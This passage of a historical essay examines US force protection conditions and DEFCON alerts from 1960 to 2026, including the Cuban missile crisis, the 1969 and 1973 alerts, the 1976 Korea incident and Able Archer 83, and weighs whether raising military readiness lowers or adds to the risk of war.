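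The British government publishes the threat level but keeps the detailed measures secret. American bases post the force protection condition prominently at the gate, as Brimage-Gray (2024) reminded Defense Logistics Agency staff in *FPCON 101*, but the measures specific to each base are classified.

### When commanders raised the conditions

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American bases around the world went to Delta. The condition normally applies to the immediate area of an attack, but commanders used it everywhere because they did not know what would come next.

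Most later increases were smaller, and officials often gave only general reasons. When Northern Command raised its baseline to Bravo in May 2015, a spokesman cited a general environment of heightened threats. "This is the new normal," he told DVIDS, the military's news service. In January 2020, as war with Iran seemed possible, the command ordered extra measures without giving details. The Association of Defense Communities' *Bases beef up security as Iran standoff intensifies* (2020) reported that several bases had announced new traffic patterns and additional check-ins for guests.

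In late June 2024 several American bases in Europe, including the Army garrison in Stuttgart, raised their force protection condition to Charlie. Officials did not name a specific threat at first. News reports in July linked the increase to intelligence about possible Russian-backed sabotage.

Security at military bases in the United States next increased after Israel's first strikes on Iran in June 2025. KOAA's *USNORTHCOM announces more security at military installations* dates the announcement to Saturday, the day after the strikes began. The U.S. Northern Command's *USNORTHCOM announces additional security measures at installations* gives "world events" as the reason and adds that the command knew of no specific threats to its bases. Extra measures do not necessarily mean a higher force protection condition, but SOFREP, a military news site that tends to dramatize events, reported that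 several bases had gone to Bravo.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Bases on Guam went from Alpha to Bravo on 1 March as a precaution, according to the Marianas Business Journal. By the next day all American bases were at Bravo, although officials had no specific intelligence about when or where an attack might come.

Northern Command also ordered 11 additional measures, and local commanders could add more, according to Wigglesworth (2026) in *US military bases step up security measures as war against Iran continues*. The command kept the list secret, but a Marine base in North Carolina mentioned more identity checks and random vehicle inspections. The military also suspended a programme that let trusted people enter without visitors' passes.

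In November 2026, people outside the military were the first to notice a change at RAF Mildenhall, an American-run base in eastern England. Aircraft spotters saw unusual activity there, which prompted the questions behind *Security Levels At U.S. Bases In England Raised Without Explanation* (Altman, 2026). About 30 open-source analysts, working as a group, counted 13 aircraft leaving for Scotland, Spain and Germany, and said that Mildenhall had gone to force protection condition Charlie. The Associated Press report *US Air Force evacuates aircraft from a base in England* (ABC News, 2026) included no immediate confirmation of the condition from the Pentagon. An American official confirmed that a threat lay behind the move and called the move proactive, and The Wall Street Journal linked the threat to Iran.

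Moving the aircraft reduced what an attacker could destroy at Mildenhall, but the standard airfield measures for Charlie include no such step, so the condition was only part of the response. Four days after the first report, Altman (2026) wrote in *Suspected Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Just Triggered Security Response* that all three bases in England with American military aircraft had raised their alert levels. Security forces had just responded to suspected drones over Lakenheath, one of the three, and the Air Force reported no damage or injuries.

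### The cost of staying at a raised condition

A raised condition uses up guards' time and slows down everyone else. At Bravo, commanders put the staff who carry out security plans on call and have to be careful about approving leave. At Charlie, they call in more people and cut flying to essential missions, so pilots get less practice. Visitors also have to queue, and in March 2026 the Marine base at Twentynine Palms in California warned of delays at its gates and visitor centre.

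The Department of Defense required a process for reviewing the condition and lowering it as soon as the threat allows. It warned that keeping raised measures in place for a long time could be "counter-productive to effective security" as well as to the mission. Tired guards may search less carefully, and drivers who have shown the same pass at the same barrier for months may stop taking the check seriously.

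The evidence for fatigue is weaker than the warning suggests. The standards contain no figures for overtime, missed training or weapons that guards failed to find, and no public study appears to measure how searches deteriorate after weeks at Bravo or Charlie. Reports of queues show that raised conditions inconvenience people, not that guards become less effective. The department's judgment is plausible and draws on long experience, but outsiders cannot use it to work out how many weeks at Charlie are too many.

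Long periods at a raised condition also change what the label means. If Bravo becomes normal, a move to Bravo no longer alerts anyone, and a commander who wants people to notice has to go to Charlie or order specific additional measures. Lowering the baseline lets Bravo serve as a warning again, but the officer who lowers it may have to answer for any attack that follows, while the inconvenience of keeping it raised is spread over thousands of people waiting at gates.

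## When DEFCON was raised, and why

American leaders are publicly known to have raised the DEFCON for forces worldwide four times, in May 1960, October 1962, October 1973 and September 2001. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen other changes since 1959 that covered only a region or a unit, such as one in Korea in August 1976. In October 1969, President Nixon secretly ordered forces around the world to a higher state of readiness without changing the DEFCON.

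### The Paris summit, May 1960

The system was first used six and a half months after it took effect, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had gone to Paris for a summit two weeks after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On Sunday 15 May, Khrushchev presented demands that the American delegation thought Eisenhower could not accept. At about midnight, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates, who was also in Paris, asked for a "quiet increase in command readiness", particularly in communications, and the Joint Chiefs sent out the order.

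Gates defended the decision two and a half weeks later in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960). He had told Eisenhower and the Secretary of State beforehand, but nobody had asked him for the alert and he had not consulted the National Security Council. He ordered it mainly because the President and both secretaries were overseas and he wanted to check that the military's communications worked. He had no information that Soviet forces were massing and did not expect a surprise attack.

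In *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, Burr and Kimball (2022) describe a more worried government, whose top officials feared a Soviet move against the United States or its European allies. They write that Gates raised the DEFCON from 4 to 3 as a precaution. Gates was answering critics, so he had a motive to make the alert sound routine. The accounts are compatible, though, since he could have prepared for an attack he thought unlikely. He told a senator who asked about Pearl Harbor that he had certainly been thinking of it.

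Some commands did more than Gates intended. In one or two places, officers called in off-duty pilots so that about two more aircraft could stand alert. The alert ended within hours, but *U.S. Combat Alert* (1960), an item in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that word of it had spread widely and made some civilians nervous. Neither Gates nor Burr and Kimball mention a Soviet response. The Joint Chiefs concluded that they should hold such tests more often and without notice.

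### Cuba, October and November 1962

The 1962 alert rested on much firmer evidence, since American reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade in a televised speech on the evening of 22 October. A Department of Defense list of steps for that day scheduled many of them before the speech. At noon SAC would begin keeping more armed bombers in the air and start force generation, aiming to reach maximum readiness by noon the next day. Fighters would disperse to other airfields on a "very quiet" basis. The list also included DEFCON 3 worldwide.

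The planners thought that outsiders would not notice the force generation until after Kennedy had spoken. They also expected the dispersal of SAC's bombers to draw little comment, because SAC practised it regularly.

Most commands went to DEFCON 3, though some American forces in Europe did not. On 24 October 1962, as the blockade began, SAC alone went to DEFCON 2. The United States did reach DEFCON 2, then, but only in that one command, and American forces as a whole have never gone beyond DEFCON 3.

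The distinction mattered to people in the White House. Smithsonian magazine describes a plan to fly senior staff out of Washington by helicopter as soon as DEFCON 2 came into force, which they expected to happen if the United States moved to invade Cuba. Pierre Salinger, Kennedy's press secretary, was still in Washington three days after SAC went to DEFCON 2, when he received an envelope of instructions for his wife in case he had to go into hiding. The evacuation plan evidently referred to a wider DEFCON 2 than SAC's.

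SAC's historians, in a study from about 1963, gave its strength at DEFCON 2 as 1,479 strike aircraft and 182 missiles, carrying 2,962 nuclear weapons. They wrote that 92.5 per cent of SAC's weapon systems could launch within an hour. An average of 65 bombers were in the air at any time, within reach of targets in the Soviet Union. When accounts that draw on this study say that an eighth of SAC's bombers were airborne, they probably mean only the long-range B-52s, because an eighth of all 1,479 aircraft would be about 185. Published totals for the crisis are hard to compare without a date and a list of the aircraft included, because SAC was adding aircraft to the alert force as mechanics got them ready.

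The date of the stand-down also depends on which forces are meant. Modern reference works give 15 November as the date SAC left DEFCON 2. For the forces in general, the Joint Chiefs' authorization of 28 November is a better date. The units assigned to Cuba were still above normal readiness when Legere wrote his memorandum, two months after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles.

According to Burr and Kimball, the Soviet Union also raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during the crisis, but by less than the United States did. The open signalling and the accidents of those weeks are both relevant to whether the American alert made war less likely.

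### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam for concessions in the peace talks. Burr and Kimball write that he had planned to escalate the war in October 1969 but dropped the idea because he feared upheaval at home. He turned instead to a secret nuclear alert, hoping to worry Moscow into helping. The administration had tried a similar tactic on Hanoi earlier that year, according to the National Security Archive's summary of Burr and Kimball's book on the alert. The military had staged a "readiness test" to make it seem that it was about to mine Haiphong harbour.

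Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, sent Nixon an outline plan on 11 October. The actions had to be visible to the Soviet Union but not threatening, cost nothing extra, require no consultation with allies, leave essential missions unaffected and have a plausible explanation for the public. The Department of Defense drafted a reply for reporters who asked, saying that the forces were merely testing their readiness.

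SAC was first to stop all training flights at 8 a.m. Omaha time on 13 October, which would make the planes available for mechanics to prepare. It was also to return as many lapsed aircraft to alert as it could. Commands in Europe, the Pacific and North America were to follow two days later, so that Soviet observers would see the activity build up. Several commands had orders to reach the highest readiness they could "consistent with no change in DEFCON".

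The Sixth Fleet restricted its radio transmissions in the Mediterranean to give an impression of unusual activity. A special watch began looking for signs that the Soviet Union had noticed, and the plan was to continue until American intelligence found them. Everything was to be back to normal by 25 October.

The commanders then suggested more. The Department of Defense's *Additional Actions for US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) sets out their ideas, which General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed to phase in up to 30 October so that the signals would grow stronger:

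- Two aircraft carriers would go silent, steam 400 to 500 miles at high speed, transmit several messages and go silent again.
- Warships would leave Bahrain, Djibouti and Mombasa early, giving "operational requirements" as the reason.
- Troops in West Germany would occupy observation posts along the border.
- As many missile submarines as feasible would put to sea in the Pacific.
- SAC would load weapons on additional bombers and, from 27 October, fly six nuclear-armed B-52s on a route that avoided Canada.

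Burr and Kimball confirm that the bombers flew over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch. Some of the other items are proposals, and only ships' logs and unit histories could show whether each one happened as written. Wheeler's list made an exception to the training ban, allowing some flights from 17 to 23 October so that SAC's crews would not miss critical combat training.

In 1969 SAC stopped its training flights and loaded extra bombers while at its ordinary DEFCON, although under its 1964 checklist nearly all flying stopped only at DEFCON 2. Laird's plan does not explain why the DEFCON had to stay the same, but his conditions suggest a reason. A higher DEFCON would have set off many duties he did not want, and might have obliged the United States to consult Canada about NORAD.

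The alert failed to secure Soviet help over Vietnam. Burr and Kimball think Moscow may have found the activity pointless or not credible, because there was no crisis between the two countries to explain it. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the operation ineffective and dangerous.

### The Middle East war, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October Israeli troops had encircled Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged. At 9:35 that evening the Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone.

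*Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history from the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, reconstructs the night that followed. Kissinger met Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Thomas Moorer, and a few other officials in the White House at about 10:40 p.m. Moorer thought the Soviet threat was premeditated. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the airlift of Soviet supplies had suddenly stopped, which could mean that the Soviets were preparing the aircraft to carry troops. The group agreed on DEFCON 3 worldwide.

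Moorer sent the order at 11:41 p.m., according to the official history. Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973) puts the declaration at 12:30 a.m., Washington time. The earlier time may be for Moorer's first instruction and the later one for the formal declaration.

Kissinger and the others wanted Moscow to take the alert as a warning but doubted that it would notice the DEFCON change in time, so they sent an aircraft carrier into the Mediterranean and another towards Crete, alerted an airborne division and recalled B-52s from Guam. SAC's historians counted 71 B-52s in the first movement, while the official history gives 75. Kissinger also hoped to keep the alert from the American public, which Schlesinger thought preposterous because air defence reservists were getting phone calls ordering them back to base. Kissinger heard the news on the radio the next morning.

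The order had different effects in different places. In Montana, missile officers took their launch keys out of the safe and left them on the console. Naval forces in the Mediterranean noticed little change, since they were already shadowing Soviet warships at close quarters. The National Security Archive's *Crises, Alerts, and DEFCONS, 1961-1976* (2021) reports that 99.5 per cent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert, although most were on alert every day anyway. Bruce Blair, one of the missile officers in Montana and later a scholar of nuclear command, told Smithsonian magazine that Kissinger had no idea which operations DEFCON 3 would start.

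Brezhnev's letter and the Soviet military movements are the usual explanation for the alert. Some writers instead attribute it to reports that the Soviet Union had sent a ship carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt, along with two amphibious vessels. These reports appear in CIA briefings that the agency released in 2016. The briefings do not establish what became of the ship or its cargo.

The evidence for the letter is stronger. The official history, which draws on Moorer's notes of the meeting and records of Kissinger's telephone calls, describes a discussion focused on the letter, the airborne divisions, the airlift and shipments by sea. It doesn't mention nuclear cargo. Officials may have known about the ship and worried about it, but showing that they had received a report is weaker evidence of why they acted than a record of them discussing it as a reason would be.

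Nixon told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered the alert. Schlesinger later recalled that Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, kept leaving the meeting and returning with the President's decisions. But telephone records show that Kissinger asked Haig before the meeting whether to wake Nixon, and Haig said no. Both thought Nixon was too distraught over the Watergate scandal, which was threatening to end his presidency. The OSD Historical Office concludes that Kissinger and Schlesinger did not seek Nixon's permission. It suggests that Haig only pretended to consult him or that Schlesinger misremembered, perhaps to preserve the fiction that Nixon was in charge.

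Burr and Kimball say that Nixon was drunk. The official history says only that he was reportedly drinking heavily in the days after 20 October, and it describes him as asleep on the night of the alert. He approved the measures the next morning. Schlesinger was himself in the chain of command, so the order may have been valid without Nixon's approval.

The officials had misread Soviet intentions. Brezhnev had added the threat to the letter himself as a bluff, and the Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene. His government detected the alert at once. Some of his colleagues wanted to mobilise in reply, but he refused and decided to wait for Nixon to calm down and explain himself. The Soviet Union never sent the troops, but it had not been preparing to, so the alert can't have done much to prevent it.

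On 25 October, Schlesinger asked whether he should lower the DEFCON. Kissinger wanted to keep it up until midnight, because lowering it right after a United Nations vote on the ceasefire would make the alert look like a pressure tactic, so it stayed up for several more hours. SAC returned to normal on 26 October, though three days later it was still ordering more bombers home from Guam. The Sixth Fleet returned to normal in mid-November.

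### Korea, August 1976

On 18 August 1976 North Korean soldiers with axes killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a poplar tree in the border zone between the two Koreas. The Joint Chiefs raised American forces in Korea from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 at the direction of President Ford's White House. Nobody in Washington or Seoul knew why the North Koreans had attacked, though officials assumed that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-Sung, had ordered it.

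The higher DEFCON was part of a plan to go back and cut the tree down. Trucks moved artillery and ammunition to bunkers near the border, and B-52s flew up from Guam. A message in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's file on the incident, *Korea* (1976), discusses sending 18 F-4 and 20 F-111 aircraft and warns that lawyers would probably find that this "substantially enlarges" American forces in the area. The law that requires a president to report such deployments to Congress uses a similar phrase.

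On the morning of 21 August, engineers with chain saws cut the tree down to a stump in a few minutes. North Korean troops stood by, and one of their leaders later offered something close to an apology. The air force historian Jerome Martin told Smithsonian magazine that the DEFCON change had served both of its expected purposes, making the forces readier and signalling that the United States might act. The effect of the DEFCON change itself cannot be isolated, because North Korea faced bombers, artillery and infantry at the same time, although a radar navigator on one of the B-52s recalled that the bombers from Guam carried no bombs.

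### Desert Storm and 11 September

Some reference works list a second DEFCON 2 in January 1991, at the start of the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but the evidence is thin. Robert Ruby, a newspaper reporter aboard the battleship USS Wisconsin, heard the captain announce that the ship was at DEFCON 2. Smithsonian magazine, which recounts this, refers to a regional change before the war but leaves 1991 off its list of worldwide alerts. Burr and Kimball call the 1973 alert the last major one until 2001.

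Ruby's story is reasonable evidence that the captain believed the ship was at DEFCON 2, which would be unsurprising for a ship about to go into combat. It doesn't show that SAC was at DEFCON 2, which some reference works claim. None of these accounts cites an order, so until one is found, the safest conclusion is that some forces in the Gulf region may have reached DEFCON 2.

The alert of 11 September 2001 is much better established, although most of the public detail comes from secondary accounts. According to these accounts, Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, ordered DEFCON 3 and told forces to stand by for DEFCON 2, and the level came down to DEFCON 4 on 14 September. Blair says officials knew a worldwide DEFCON 3 was poorly suited to terrorists in hijacked airliners, but used it as the fastest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The force protection conditions normally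 govern base security.

Whatever the motive, the order also put the other DEFCON 3 measures into effect. NORAD's command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain shut its blast doors, bomber and missile bases went on short-notice alert, and procedures to keep the government running restricted the movements of the President and Vice President.

Commands have made exceptions to a worldwide DEFCON. In 1973, SAC left five missile sites off alert because it was about to hand them to contractors for modernisation, and it decided not to recall reconnaissance staff from leave. Blair told Smithsonian magazine that leaders who have second thoughts about a worldwide DEFCON can cancel it but cannot adjust its parts, which may be true for the White House.

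| Date | Who ordered it | Forces and level | What they knew | How long | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | Gates, through the Joint Chiefs | Worldwide, DEFCON 3 | Khrushchev was wrecking the summit; no sign of Soviet forces massing | Hours | None recorded |
| October–November 1962 | Kennedy administration | Most commands at DEFCON 3, SAC at DEFCON 2 | Photographs of missile sites in Cuba | SAC at DEFCON 2 for about three weeks | Soviet forces raised their own alert, but less far |
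| October 1969 | Nixon, through Laird and Wheeler | Selected forces worldwide, no change of DEFCON | No new threat | Planned for 13 to 30 October | No help over Vietnam |
| October 1973 | Kissinger and Schlesinger, through Moorer | Worldwide, DEFCON 3 | Brezhnev's letter and Soviet military movements | SAC under two days; Sixth Fleet about three weeks | Brezhnev noticed and chose not to react |
| August 1976 | Ford's White House, through the Joint Chiefs | Korea, DEFCON 3 | Two officers dead, motive unknown | At least until 21 August | North Korea let the tree-cutting go ahead |
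| September 2001 | Rumsfeld | Worldwide, DEFCON 3 | Attacks on American cities, with more possible | About three days | None recorded |

### Danger, messages and caution

The Cuban crisis best supports treating the DEFCON as a measure of danger, because the threat was real and the command with the most nuclear weapons went to the highest level of the three alerts. In 1960 Gates raised readiness even though he saw no sign of an attack. In 1973 officials sincerely but wrongly believed that Soviet troops might be on their way. The 1973 level is therefore much better evidence of what a few tired people in Washington thought at midnight than of what Moscow was planning.

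Dangerous moments have also passed without a major change in DEFCON. Burr and Kimball mention false warnings of missile attack and the possibility that Soviet leaders misunderstood a NATO exercise in 1983, but they record no major DEFCON alert from that period. People who use DEFCON as a gauge of danger tend to forget scares that didn't lead to an alert.

Sometimes a raised level reflected what the United States was about to do. Forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3 while their commanders were preparing to return to Panmunjom to cut down the tree, and SAC went to DEFCON 2 as the navy began the blockade of Cuba. Commanders expected an opponent to react to these moves and prepared for that. The danger was real, but it came partly from American plans, which an outsider could not have inferred from the DEFCON number.

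The wish to send a message explains most of what happened in 1973 and nearly all of what happened in 1969, but Nixon's advisers changed the DEFCON only in 1973. Even then, they added ships and bombers because they doubted that the DEFCON change would get Moscow's attention. Gates wanted no publicity, and the planners of 1962 wanted none before Kennedy's speech. If DEFCON changes were mainly meant to signal opponents, officials would presumably have tried less hard to keep them quiet.

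Caution is the most consistent motive in the cases where the DEFCON went up. Gates, Schlesinger and Rumsfeld were all acting on incomplete information, and a higher level gave them more options if things got worse. Kissinger plainly wanted to frighten Moscow as well. Still, an outsider may be able to infer little more from a rise to DEFCON 3 than that senior officials were uncertain and did not want to be caught unprepared.

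### What the records leave out

Six cases over more than forty years are too few to support a statistical claim, and they are not a random sample. Historians know most about alerts that leaked at the time or that officials later chose to declassify. Little is known about most of the dozen or more regional and unit alerts. Even for Korea, archivists removed eight pages of minutes of the 19 August 1976 crisis meeting from one Ford Library file and a one-page Joint Chiefs' briefing from another, citing national security both times. Such documents are the most likely to explain why officials chose one level over another.

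In 2009 the Air Force declined to acknowledge the alert of October 1973, even though The New York Times had explained the five DEFCONs to its readers on 26 October that year and the government had later released several documents that mention the alert. The historian William Burr had asked for SAC's chronology of the crisis and received a copy with the DEFCON blanked out. The copy still showed that the Joint Chiefs had declared it "worldwide", with no exceptions.

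Burr (2009) appealed, citing the earlier releases, which included Moorer's messages and a transcript of Kissinger telling the British ambassador about the alert. The Air Force replied that disclosure would cause "serious damage to the national security", although it had already declassified a detailed account of SAC at DEFCON 2 during the Cuban crisis.

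## Whether raising readiness lowers or adds to the danger

Raising readiness changes what an opponent sees and how crews handle their weapons. It could make war less likely by persuading the opponent not to attack, or more likely by frightening the opponent or causing an accident, and a single alert could have both effects. Nobody can rerun a crisis without the change in DEFCON, so the evidence consists of arguments about how alerts work, reports of mishaps, and estimates based on a handful of crises.

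### LeMay's case for an alert

On 22 October, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a memorandum, *Additional Decisions* (1962), that included many of the steps planned for the day of Kennedy's speech about Cuba. LeMay noted that the draft speech promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. He wanted the forces that would carry out the threat to start preparing before Kennedy made it.

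LeMay argued that higher readiness was a "clear warning" to the Soviet Union and its allies, should be a "powerful deterrent" to any major countermove, and would give the President "maximum flexibility" in choosing what to do next. Bombers in the air or scattered across many airfields are also harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so an enemy has less to gain by striking first.

He also wanted the move to DEFCON 3 to avoid "undue public notice". A warning can be both clear and quiet if Soviet intelligence officers notice more than American newspaper readers do. But for several hours, anyone in Moscow who noticed would have seen bombers preparing and heard no explanation.

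LeMay cited the crises over Lebanon and the Taiwan Strait as cases where readiness had worked. Neither became a major war, but that doesn't show that the Soviet Union or China would otherwise have attacked. It is also hard to tell how much readiness mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, because Khrushchev also faced a naval blockade and a possible invasion, and Kennedy privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History* (Leitenberg, 1995) surveys decades of nuclear threats and alerts and leaves open whether anyone gained politically from them.

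### Sagan's case against relying on alerts

Scott Sagan set out the risks in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985). Large organisations carry out an alert through thousands of details that the leaders who ordered it don't know about. In 1960, for instance, Gates got a more extensive alert than he had asked for. The opponent sees part of the activity and may raise its own readiness as a precaution. Each government can then mistake the other's precaution for preparation to attack, at a time when crews on both sides are closer to using their weapons.

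Sagan thought earlier American alerts were a poor guide to the next one because the Soviet Union had never answered with a full alert of its own. He also saw a danger in always keeping readiness low, since vulnerable forces might tempt an enemy to attack.

An incident during the Berlin crisis of 1961 shows why the opponent's readiness matters. Signals at SAC headquarters suggested that an enemy might have destroyed a missile-warning radar, and the telephone lines to air defence headquarters were dead. Bombers went to their runways. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a contemporary account, reports that the officers doubted this was an attack partly because they had no intelligence of Soviet preparations. The same breakdown would have looked much more like an attack if Soviet bombers had been on alert.

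### Mishaps during the Cuban alert

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes what went wrong inside the American forces in October 1962. He was testing two theories about dangerous technology. One is that well-run organisations can make it very safe through training and backup systems. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Sagan had expected the nuclear forces to support the more optimistic theory but found more evidence for Perrow's.

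On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the klaxon for take-off instead. Pilots ran to interceptors that carried nuclear weapons. They knew there would be no practice scrambles during the alert, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer drove towards the aircraft flashing his lights to stop them.

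The next day, a crew at Vandenberg in California launched an Atlas missile over the Pacific. According to the passage from Sagan's book in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), the missile had been ready for a test when DEFCON 3 took effect. SAC had since put nuclear warheads on other test missiles there, under its agreement with Air Force Systems Command. The test went ahead on schedule, apparently because nobody considered how it might look to a Soviet observer who knew of the warheads.

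In Montana, technicians used improvised equipment to rush the first Minuteman missiles into service. The design required crews in separate launch centres to agree before a missile could fire, but only one centre was ready. The extra missiles gave the President more of the flexibility that LeMay wanted, but they lacked this safeguard against unauthorized launch.

On 27 October a U-2 pilot on an air-sampling flight to the North Pole lost his way and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. The American fighters were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of DEFCON 3.

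The following morning, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba because of the crisis. A satellite came over the horizon while somebody was running a test tape that simulated a Cuban launch, and the operators mistook the combination for an attack. They realised their error only after the predicted impact time had passed without an explosion.

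The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World from Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) recounts a more alarming story from a single witness, John Bordne, who served on a missile crew on Okinawa. On 28 October the first part of a code in a routine radio message matched the crew's own code, which meant that special instructions followed. In Bordne's account the instructions were to launch, and his captain held back partly because he expected DEFCON 1 to come first. Other veterans of the missile force have disputed the story, and no copy of the order has been found.

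Sagan's cases are better documented and show how the alert created hazards. It put nuclear weapons on fighters, pointed a radar in a new direction and meant that pilots could no longer assume a klaxon was a drill. The cases don't show how close any mishap came to causing a war. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, points out that several things must go wrong before an accidental launch, and that in most known incidents only one or two did. It adds that safety measures are more likely to erode under the pressure of a crisis.

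The cases also do not prove that mishaps were more frequent than usual, because Sagan searched the records of October 1962 more thoroughly than anyone has searched those of an ordinary month from the same period.

### What Soviet leaders heard

On 24 October, the day SAC went to DEFCON 2, its commander, General Thomas Power, spoke to his forces over uncoded radio. He told them the situation was serious and they were well prepared. He asked for calm judgment and told anyone unsure of an instruction to telephone. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis, later described the open transmission as an attempt to impress Soviet listeners. Washington had authorized DEFCON 2, but there is no sign that it authorized the broadcast.

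Power's message, which Sagan printed in his book, is mostly about avoiding mistakes. He may have been trying to steady his crews, to frighten Moscow, or both. Sending it uncoded was a quick way to reach every base, and any experienced commander would have known that Soviet operators listened to American military radio.

The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, reported that Soviet military intelligence intercepted the order putting SAC on nuclear alert. On 25 October Khrushchev told his colleagues that he was willing to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The timing fits LeMay's theory, but rumours of an American invasion were also reaching Moscow, and historians have found no record that Khrushchev gave Power's broadcast as his reason.

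A letter from Khrushchev is better evidence that raising readiness also added to the danger. He wrote to Kennedy on 28 October that, with everything at combat readiness, Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the stray U-2 for a nuclear bomber. He had an interest in making Kennedy feel responsible, but he was describing the kind of accident that worried Sagan.

The timing of the Soviet alerts makes it hard to say that the American alert caused them. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report in an appendix that Soviet forces were on alert for almost the same 30 days as American forces. They also cite a National Security Agency history according to which Soviet strategic forces went on alert three times in September and October because of worries about Cuba. The Soviet Union was therefore reacting at least partly to the wider confrontation.

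The two forces also differed in their usual readiness. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that early Soviet missiles stood on duty without warheads, and that there is no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons. A Soviet alert could bring weapons out of storage and still leave them less ready than SAC's were on a normal day.

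### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, had to decide whether to raise readiness in reply to a Soviet alert. NATO was partway through Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Perroots (1989) recalled in *End of Tour Report Addendum* that the week had felt no tenser than usual.

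On 5 November, Perroots read a report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' notice, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every regiment. One squadron had trouble balancing its load, and his analysts thought this might be because it was fitting real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

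The American commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether he should raise the readiness of real forces in response. Perroots advised him to watch and wait because the evidence didn't justify raising it. In the exercise, NATO's imaginary forces had by then reached an advanced stage of alert called State Orange, and some bases were simulating the preparation of combat aircraft.

In December, Perroots learned of another intelligence report, which said that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also been on alert and had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Later, the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, who was spying for Britain, reported that analysts in Moscow had expected a Western attack to come from State Orange. A real American alert would therefore have begun while NATO was simulating the condition those analysts feared. Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would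 have given had he known all this.

NATO had also made the exercise more realistic. According to a British intelligence report from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive, forces in earlier exercises started at General Alert and stayed there. In 1983 they simulated moving from normal readiness through several alert phases, so Soviet listeners could hear NATO raising its readiness step by step.

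American officials later disagreed about how close war had been. Analysts argued in 1984 that Moscow would not have limited its alert to selected air units if it had expected an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, after Perroots complained, and criticised that reasoning because, according to the State Department's account, the analysts had not specified what other precautions they would have expected to see. The board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and praised Perroots for not escalating.

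Historians with access to Eastern European archives are more sceptical. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) found no sign that Soviet leaders considered a first strike or believed that the exercise concealed one. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed domestic business when it met on 15 November. RYaN, the Soviet project to predict a surprise attack from hundreds of indicators, was still in development, and officials didn't settle its list of indicators until 1986.

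Miles also notes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Someone who feared that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike would be unlikely to have ended the alert that day. Some missile officers did go to a higher state of alert, but their superiors told them this was because of the national holiday on 7 November.

American intelligence recorded what Soviet aircraft did but could not determine why. Much of the evidence on motives comes from retired Soviet officers, who might not want to admit to panic, and from the governments of Soviet allies, which Moscow may not have told everything. Miles makes the stronger case about the top leadership, but his findings are compatible with a real alert among air units whose commanders were more worried than the Politburo was.

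The dispute extended to public access to the records. The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in an official history in 2021. According to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, the volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without 15 pages on Able Archer. The courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum. On 14 November 2025 the National Security Archive put the missing pages back online with other records.

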